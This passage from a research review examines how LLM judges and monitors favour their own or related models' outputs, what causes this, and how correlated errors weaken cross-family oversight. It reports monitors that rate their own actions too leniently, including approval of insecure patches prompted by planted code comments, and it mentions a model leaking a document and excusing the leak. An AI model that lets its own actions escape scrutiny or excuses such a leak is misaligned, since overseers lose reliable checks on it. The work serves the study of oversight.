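*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of fixed-answer comparison with much newer models. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The two judges in a family placed the family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than the six outside judges did.

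Ansari and colleagues caution that the family figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it can't show whether the other model in the family has a preference of its own. But the two averages can be separated with a little algebra. Let $u$ be the advantage that an answer gets from its author and $v$ the advantage that it gets from the author's relative, both measured against the six outside judges. The family figure is the average of the two. The self-preference figure compares the author with seven judges, one of which is the relative. Therefore

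$$\frac{u+v}{2} = 1.27, \qquad u - \frac{v}{7} = 1.22,$$

which gives $u \approx 1.39$ and $v \approx 1.16$. If relatives had ranked like outsiders, the family figure would have been only about 0.61. On average, then, a judge favoured its relative's answer almost as much as its own.

These averages may hide large differences between families. Self-preference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the GPT models may also account for much of the family effect. No physicians had ranked the answers when the results came out, so some of the favoured answers may have deserved their ranks.

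Two smaller checks found less favouritism. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge gave their smaller relatives win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than the other judges did, while a Qwen judge gave its relative a win rate 2.8 points lower. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Each judge scored its own family's accuracy 5 or 6 points out of 100 higher than the other judge did, but the Gemini judge scored the quality of GPT's descriptions 10 points higher than the GPT judge did.

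It is also unclear where a family ends. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions. They adjusted the scores for each judge's leniency and each writer's quality. Four of the models come from different developers but were built on Qwen language models, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were above average. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four had more above-average scores. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors, which reuse parts of its design or training data.

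Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared components and training data cause the pattern, but they didn't test this, and the pattern itself is tentative because it rests on so few models. If it holds up, using a judge from another developer may not avoid the bias, since the two models could still share components or training data. A judge may also favour models trained on text it generated, a problem known as *Preference Leakage*.

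### From preferring an answer to flagging a trait

A preference of 5 or 7 points matters a lot for rankings. The average lift in the four-family study is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models at the top of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable. But an annotator that only has to label whether a transcript contains a lie can favour an answer from its own model family and still flag the lie.

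Suppose the same leniency did carry over and lowered the log-odds that an annotator flags a related model by 0.3, about the size of the family coefficient before the likelihood adjustment. By a rough calculation, an annotator that catches 95% of cases in an unrelated model would catch 93% in a related one. A sensitivity of 80% would fall to 75%, and 50% would fall to 43%. Leniency of this size would do little harm when the trait is obvious and more when it is a close call.

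Pombal and colleagues' study of yes-or-no criteria is the best available test of whether favouritism extends to a model's family, as it also measured judges' leniency toward other models in their family. The ratios below work like the self-preference ratio, but use those models' failures instead of the judge's own.

| Judge | Code tests | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.9 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 9.0 | 1.10 |
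| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 1.10 |

GPT-5 caught about 78% of the test failures in code by its relative GPT-oss-120B, compared with 98% for unrelated models and 62% for its own code. The drop of about 20 points between unrelated models and its relative is much larger than the paired comparisons would suggest. But the two Claude judges, which were lenient toward each other's code, were slightly harsher on each other's medical answers than on those of unrelated models, so a family preference measured on one task is a poor guide to preferences on another.

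Shared misreadings or harder bugs could produce the large ratios without any favouritism, as with GPT-5's own code. The difficulty checks covered only how judges treated their own outputs. The medical ratios are even less certain, because a majority vote of models served as the ground truth.

A small overall preference also can't rule out a serious blind spot for a rare trait. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain subtle flattery and a related judge never flags it. Even if every miss changed the winner, only 2% of comparisons would be affected, so the family preference would rise by at most 2 points. The judge's sensitivity to flattery in that model would still be zero. Another judge might have a 7-point preference just because it favours its family's way of organising an answer, yet flag every case of flattery.

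## What makes a model lenient toward its own work or a relative's?

The remedy for a lenient judge depends on why it is lenient. Researchers have run experiments on four possible causes: the judge recognises its own text, it favours text it finds predictable, it favours models that learned from its output, or the conversation makes an action look like its own. A fifth possible cause, that the judge and its relative share the same standards, is still a hypothesis.

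### Recognising its own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then saw pairs of summaries and was asked, in separate questions, which one it had written and which one was better. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time.

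The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, or trained them further, to recognize their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90% with 500 training articles. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them, and training on one news source had the same effect on summaries from the other.

As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models followed the same linear trend between self-recognition and self-preference, which suggests that the link isn't peculiar to recognition training. But rising confidence could also explain the link, because both scores measure how much probability a model assigns to its own summary, and fine-tuning made the models generally more confident. A model that leaned slightly toward its own text on both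 questions would lean further on both as it became more confident, even if neither answer influenced the other. The team also had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, and they acknowledge that their experiments can't prove that recognition causes the preference.

Later work found that models do not reliably recognize their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models, and most rarely identified any text as their own. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models did little better than chance.

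*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. Across up to 21 models, models recognised their own text better when they compared two texts than when they saw only one. They also tended to claim whichever text they thought was better. In paired comparisons, how often a model claimed its own text closely tracked how often it preferred that text, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation in one explained by the other) between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the type of task. A judgement of quality may therefore partly produce what looks like recognition, rather than recognition producing the preference. But quality doesn't fully explain the results. In the standard paired format, 21 of 23 model set-ups had an estimated accuracy above 50% against opponents of equal strength, and for 17 of them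 the difference from chance was statistically clear.

The same study contains the best causal test so far. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. When it later ranked answers to general instructions, it placed Qwen's answers 1.14 positions higher than before. Training a Qwen model to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B had a smaller effect of 0.33 positions. Getting better at telling styles apart would not by itself have shifted the judges' preferences toward the model whose text they had learned to claim.

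However, the training may have taught the models something simpler, since a model that has practised picking Qwen's text may keep picking it whatever the question is. The effect also varied between models, as training them to recognise their own text raised self-preference in GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B but lowered it in Llama 3.1 8B under five of the seven training conditions.

### Disguising the author

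Another approach is to edit the text and leave the judge unchanged. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. The models then judged pairs of answers. The main analysis covered pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Judges were more likely to prefer their wrong answer when they recognised it as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

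Replacing two words of the judge's explanation with synonyms reduced both recognition and self-preference. The edits had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the text, and human raters found the two versions equally good, which suggests that the edits didn't work by making the explanation worse. Restyling code without changing what it did also made two Llama judges less likely to favour their own faulty programs.

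Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all difference in style by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, but self-preference went up. With both answers in its own style, the judge apparently favoured the one that matched its own conclusion. Disguising an answer's style can therefore reduce stylistic bias, but it won't help a judge that still reaches the wrong answer.

These experiments used paired comparisons, whereas an annotator usually reads one transcript. Pombal and colleagues provide some evidence on yes-or-no labels. They asked each of nine open-weight judges whether it had written each output. On the coding tests, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. A ratio below 1 means the judges were stricter with the unrecognised programs than with code from unrelated models.

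That is a large difference, but a judge that wrongly thinks a program is good may both claim to have written it and pass it. On IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, the two ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to tell apart. GPT-5 had by far the largest self-preference on code, but it wasn't one of the nine judges, so recognition remains untested in its case.

### Favouring predictable text

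A judge could favour its own writing without recognising it, just because the writing is easy for it to predict. Wataoka and colleagues proposed this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, and measured predictability by perplexity. If $p_i$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, given everything before it, the perplexity of the text is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

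A perplexity of 4 means the judge was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the judge, and a model's own output tends to have low perplexity when that model scores it.

One experiment used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. Four of the six model judges favoured low-perplexity answers, meaning text the judge finds more predictable, more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. If that is generally true, self-preference is only a side effect of a preference for familiar text, and judges would also favour answers from related models.

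The theory's main weakness is that it wasn't tested on GPT-4, which had the largest bias of the eight models in the study. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and only 42.5% of the time when they preferred its rival's. OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate GPT-4's perplexity. The six judges in the perplexity test were small models from 2023. Wataoka and colleagues later found that several Llama models also favored predictable answers, but had no human votes on those models' own answers.

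Later research suggests that predictability is at most part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges comparing answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which means perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judges also favoured English over Chinese answers in ways that perplexity didn't explain.

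Pombal and colleagues likewise found that recognition and output length predicted self-preference better than perplexity did. Their estimates for high-perplexity text are very imprecise, probably because few of a judge's own outputs have high perplexity. The strongest support for familiarity is still the 61% drop in family preference that Awuni and colleagues found after adjusting for likelihood, but either familiar wording or shared standards could explain that drop.

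Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the task. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then rated every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made it.

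Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for quality and for each judge's severity, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

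They see this as evidence against familiarity as an explanation. It does count against the idea that judges favour whatever they would have chosen themselves, but it is weaker evidence on whether judges favour predictable wording, because none of them had written the sentences.

### Preferences passed on through training data

Developers often train one model on text written by another, and the new model may pick up habits that the older one rewards when it acts as a judge. Li, Sun and colleagues studied this in *Preference Leakage* (ICLR 2026). GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The team trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, and the three original models then judged the students against one another.

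Let $w_{AB}$ be the win rate that judge $B$ gives to the student trained on $A$'s text. The published leakage score for a pair of judges simplifies to

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_{AA}-w_{AB}}{w_{AA}+w_{AB}}+\frac{w_{BB}-w_{BA}}{w_{BB}+w_{BA}}\right].$$

Each fraction compares two judges' verdicts on the same student, so a student's quality alone doesn't raise the score. If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge's student 38%, the score would be 24%.

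With Mistral 7B as the student, the average score over two benchmarks was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger Qwen student produced the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% for the same pairs. All the large scores come from pairs that include Gemini. The near-zero scores don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair, since two judges with the same bias would also agree with each other.

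Li and colleagues next varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, but only for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, with Mistral students.

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
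| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. The judge favoured this new student almost as much as one that learned from it directly. Family relationships between models had a weaker effect. If the two judges were equally biased, a score of 8.9% would mean a split of about 54 to 46, and 2.8% a split of about 51 to 49.

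The student's training method also mattered. When the larger models only chose between two answers and the student trained on those choices, the score was 5.2%. In this experiment, training on a model's writing therefore seems to pass on more of what that model rewards than training on its choices does. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of training text that came from the related model, with no obvious safe level.

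A judge doesn't seem to need to recognize its own student's answers to show this kind of leniency. When asked to identify those answers, the three judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. The students' answers did differ detectably, since a small text classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time.

Part of that signature is style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing only formatting reduced it to 9.8%, and removing only characteristic wording reduced it to 11.2%. Because the experiment changed the text, it is better evidence that surface features have an influence than a correlation with perplexity is. The result agrees with an earlier finding by Chen, Wang and colleagues that response style affects self-preference.

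But rewriting isn't a reliable fix. For Llama and Gemini, removing style lowered the score only from 18.8% to 14.6%. In a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing slightly increased GPT-4's bias toward models that had learned from its output. The main experiment had no human verdicts, so some of the preference may have been for real merits that one judge noticed and the other missed.

Developers seldom disclose all their training data, so it can be hard to tell whether an annotator from another company is related to the model under study in this way.

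### When the action looks like the judge's own

Self-attribution bias depends on where the text appears, whereas the three causes so far depend on the text itself. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models on code and computer-use tasks, comparing the fresh-conversation baseline with two other layouts. The previous-turn layout puts the action in the model's own earlier turn. In the same-turn layout, the model produces the action and rates it within one response.

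The clearest results come from code patches for real software problems, because each patch either passes or fails the project's tests. The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}}).$$

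The judge's AUROC, where 1 means it separates passing from failing patches perfectly and 0.5 means it is guessing, was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.89 in the same-turn layout and 0.92 in the previous-turn layout. Given 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the judge would misorder about 1 pair in the baseline and about 11 in the same-turn layout.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a uniform increase would not have lowered it. It dropped because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so raising the cut-off can't fully correct the problem. In another test, comments planted in the code had led models to write insecure patches. In one setting of that test, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch.

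The effect was much weaker when the action came from a different model. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's passing patches from its failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn layouts. That comparison changes both the judge and the author, but across many combinations of judge and author, inflation was also greatest when the two were the same model.

This makes the problem easy to miss. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions may measure 0.99 for a monitor that scores 0.89 once deployed. Such tests can even show the opposite effect. When Khullar and colleagues had models rate the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written, the self-attributing layout made seven of the ten models harsher on average, Gemma 3 27B by 2.4 points.

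The amount that Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the code had no consistent effect on the bias.

The results of Chae and colleagues seem to contradict the finding by Khullar and colleagues that stating who wrote the code has little effect. Chae and colleagues had their judges rate story selections again, with each selection labelled as the judge's own or another model's. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten judges scored higher under it. Most judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, while the rest did only one of the two.

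The two results are close when each is measured against its own scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, 0.43 points is about 7% of the range, while the differences that Khullar and colleagues found were typically no more than 5% of theirs. The effect of a stated author also depends on the question. When the ten judges rated research proposals out of 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points but slightly lowered the score for feasibility. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, revealing the models' names reduced self-preference by about 8%. A stated author can shift a rating a little in either direction, so hiding names is unlikely to remove much leniency.

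Nobody has established why an action in the model's own turn has a larger effect. Khullar and colleagues suspect that the model recognises its action, since the effect depends so much on who produced the action. But St. Amand and colleagues found that models were worse at identifying their own text when it appeared in their earlier turns. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can distinguish intended from unintended output by checking the text against internal traces of what they had been about to write. This check is one possible explanation, because it might influence a rating even if the model can't identify its text when asked, but no experiment has linked the check to ratings.

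The simple remedy is still to have the model judge the actions in a new conversation. A developer who prefers the cheaper option of asking a follow-up question in the same conversation should at least test it on actions the same model has just taken.

Starting a fresh conversation doesn't reduce bias from recognition, familiarity or inherited preferences, because the judge and the text stay the same. These biases could also be present in the baseline ratings, and comparing layouts wouldn't reveal them. The experiments were also short, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

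### Sharing the same standards

A judge could notice a behaviour but find it acceptable because it shares the agent's standards. If a developer trains two models to the same norms, one may act in a way that those norms allow and the other may approve. For instance, both might consider it helpful to fix a problem the user hadn't mentioned, while an outside reader would say the agent had exceeded its instructions.

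Wataoka and colleagues describe an example in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 gave the list straight away. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may judge answers of similar quality by how well they follow the models' own policies.

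Other results are consistent with this idea. In *Preference Leakage*, judges showed the least bias on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems, where standards have little room to differ. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was stronger on medical criteria about communication than on criteria without a topic label. The odds ratio was 6.5, but with an uncertainty interval from about 1.1 to 38. Style could explain both patterns equally well, because it also has more influence when there is no definite answer.

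Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment comes closest to directly testing whether shared standards make a judge lenient. The judges still favoured answers they agreed with after paraphrasing had removed the difference in style. But they were agreeing with factual answers about a passage, which is different from approving of a behaviour. None of these experiments changed a judge's norms while keeping its other abilities the same, so the role of shared standards remains a hypothesis.

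It also can't explain every case of leniency. Claude Opus 4 condemned the document leak when shown it in a fresh conversation, so its leniency toward its own leak must have another cause.

Tests for favouritism would probably miss shared standards. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 8% of a related model's transcripts and 2% of an unrelated model's, and the judge excuses half the cases in each. It reports 4% and 1%, but shows no family preference because its sensitivity is 50% for both models. An unrelated judge with stricter norms might catch nearly all the cases and report a difference of about 6 points instead of 3.

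One could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model to different norms and having both label the same transcripts. An easier test is to ask the annotator two separate questions, first whether the agent did something and then whether it was acceptable. If related and unrelated judges agree on what the agent did but not on whether it was acceptable, their standards differ.

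## Do related models make the same mistakes, and does a judge from another family catch them?

Related models make the same mistakes somewhat more often than unrelated ones, but the difference is usually modest because nearly all language models share many mistakes. Models can share a mistake without favouring each other, so a judge from another family catches fewer of these mistakes than one might expect, and a more accurate judge can be the better choice.

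### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the team looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On HELM, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

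A regression then estimated which features of a pair predict more agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer predicted 6.6 points more agreement, and a shared base architecture predicted a further 7.6 points. On HELM, a shared developer predicted only 2.2 points more, and accuracy mattered far more. The regression predicts about 74% agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average models.

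Agreement can easily exceed the rate expected from random guessing, though. If one wrong option is tempting, any two readers will tend to choose it, so 60% agreement doesn't prove that the models share a defect that other readers lack. Even so, changing the judge won't remove the error if the new judge tends to choose the same option.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity, called CAPA, that adjusts for accuracy and also uses the models' probabilities. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that two models assign to option $o$. Their observed agreement over $N$ questions is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

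$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give the correct option, and every question has $k$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

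The last step is the same as in Cohen's kappa. For example, two models that are each certain of their answers and right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. If the trend continues, a judge from another developer will become a less independent check as models improve.

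### Judges that share the mistakes they grade

An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how a judge can inflate the scores of related models without favouring them. They made one model the judge and used its answers as the answer key for all the others. The judge never read the other models' answers, so it couldn't recognise or prefer any of them. Even so, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and the inflation tended to be larger for models from the same provider or with the same architecture. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

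In an invented example, a model gets 30% of questions wrong, the judge gets 20% wrong, and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those shared failures, the judge marks a wrong answer as right on 9% of all questions and a right answer as wrong on 5%, so the model looks 4 percentage points more accurate than it is. For a related model that gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 80% of the shared failures, the inflation would be 7 points.

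In a more realistic test, Goel and colleagues had nine judges read free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions and mark each answer right or wrong without a key. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and their CAPA with each judge. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

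Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and compare it to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one would produce the same correlation, and the experiment can't distinguish that error from a preference for similar models. The correlation held across models from different developers, which suggests that similarity matters beyond family membership.

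The best evidence for using a judge from another family comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They had 21 instruction-tuned or reasoning models check their own and one another's solutions to nine kinds of problem, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong solutions written by themselves or others in their family, but slightly fewer of those written by models from other families. Models also accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two came from different families.

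The benefit of a verifier was measured as its gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. Gains were largest across families and smallest when models checked themselves. However, this compares the same verifier on different solvers, the kind of comparison that was misleading in the four-family study by Awuni and colleagues. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them, its gain is 12 points for a solver that is right 80% of the time and 25 points for one that is right half the time. Verifiers from strong families have strong relatives, whose solutions leave less room for a gain and may contain mistakes that are harder to spot.

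### Why accuracy can matter more than diversity

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of diversity. They study false agreement, where two judges accept the same false claim and so neither objects. If the false claim is that a transcript lacks some trait, both judges fail to flag the transcript.

Let $E_1$ equal 1 when the first judge accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects the claim, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second judge. Their averages over all false claims are the error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both judges accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of the two errors is therefore $\text{FA} - p_1p_2$. A variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$,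 so the correlation of the errors is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{FA}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. A more diverse judge reduces $\rho$, while a more accurate judge reduces the first term and usually the second. False agreement can never exceed the error rate of the more accurate judge.

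In the table below, the first judge always accepts 10% of false claims. The correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 within families and 0.26 across families.

| Second judge | Its error rate | $\rho$ | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Another family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Another family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |

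Using a second judge from another family lowers false agreement by about a fifth if the new judge is equally accurate. Halving the second judge's error rate lowers it by about a third, even without changing families. A judge from another family loses the whole benefit of its lower correlation if it accepts 15% of false claims. Changing families would help much more if it made the judges' errors independent, since false agreement between two judges with 10% error rates would then be only 1%. On average, no family change in the study came close to independence.

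### What changing families achieved

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers compared every available pair of models on each dataset, which gave 498 results.

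The team obtained judgements in two ways. They measured the probability a model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true, and they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that separate true from false claims using the model's internal activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits the boundary by logistic regression. The family comparison used the probes.

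| Probe | Pair | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors. False agreement fell by only 0.9 points with one probe and rose by 0.5 points with the other.

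Part of the explanation is that OLMo and GPT-J each contributed only one model, so these models could appear only in cross-family pairs. They were also less accurate than average, which made those pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the accuracy gap disappeared, but the correlation was still lower across families. With logistic probes, false agreement was then 8.4% both within and across families. With mass-mean probes, it was still higher within families (9.8%) than across them (8.9%), but that difference was no longer statistically clear among models of similar size.

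False agreement for individual pairs ranged from about 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its models came from different families. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors could lead to more false agreement. On the simple facts, the least correlated pair had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On the passage questions, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of diversity.

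Reading the models' activations instead of their answers helped for the same reason. With both methods set to call the same number of claims true, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors, so nearly all the improvement came from higher accuracy. Only the probes were trained on labelled claims, so this is more a comparison of two practical options than a controlled experiment.

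### Counting shared contradictions without labels

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, and developers who need judges don't have that information. The consistency floor gives a minimum for false agreement without labels. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one claim is that 61 is less than 72 and the other is that 61 is greater than 72. If two judges both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The floor is the share of pairs on which this happens.

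Suppose two judges read 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both judges also accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. When both judges flip a pair, their answers look the same as two confident, correct answers, so no analysis of the unlabelled verdicts can find these shared flips without further assumptions.

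The floor is therefore least informative about judges that are consistently wrong. At the models' own thresholds, it detected 71–98% of the false agreement between their answers, depending on the dataset. But the models tended to answer yes too readily, which produced many contradictions. After correcting for this, the floor detected 30–78%. For the probes, it detected 5–77%. The lowest figure came from mass-mean probes on passage questions, where both probes had flipped the pair in 73% of false agreements.

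A similar test could give an annotator the claims "the agent deleted a file it had been told to keep" and "the agent deleted no file it had been told to keep". If two annotators accept both claims, they share an error. If both overlook the deletion, they will reject the first claim and accept the second, so the floor on shared errors will be zero even though they made the same mistake. Accepting both claims also doesn't guarantee an error if the claims are badly written and can both be true, which is a real risk with vaguer traits such as flattery.

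People can find some of the remaining errors by ranking the claims that both judges accept and reviewing the most suspect first. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on mass-mean probes' false agreements. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on the datasets it was trained on and about 0.64 on new ones. Ranking claims by the less certain probe's confidence reached 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones, and it needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Using both models' activations did no better than using only the more informative model's, and a probe trained only to recognise truth found shared errors better than the detector did.

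### How many opinions a panel is worth

If one extra judge adds little, a developer might try many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine leading models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, the effective number of votes is

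$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}.$$

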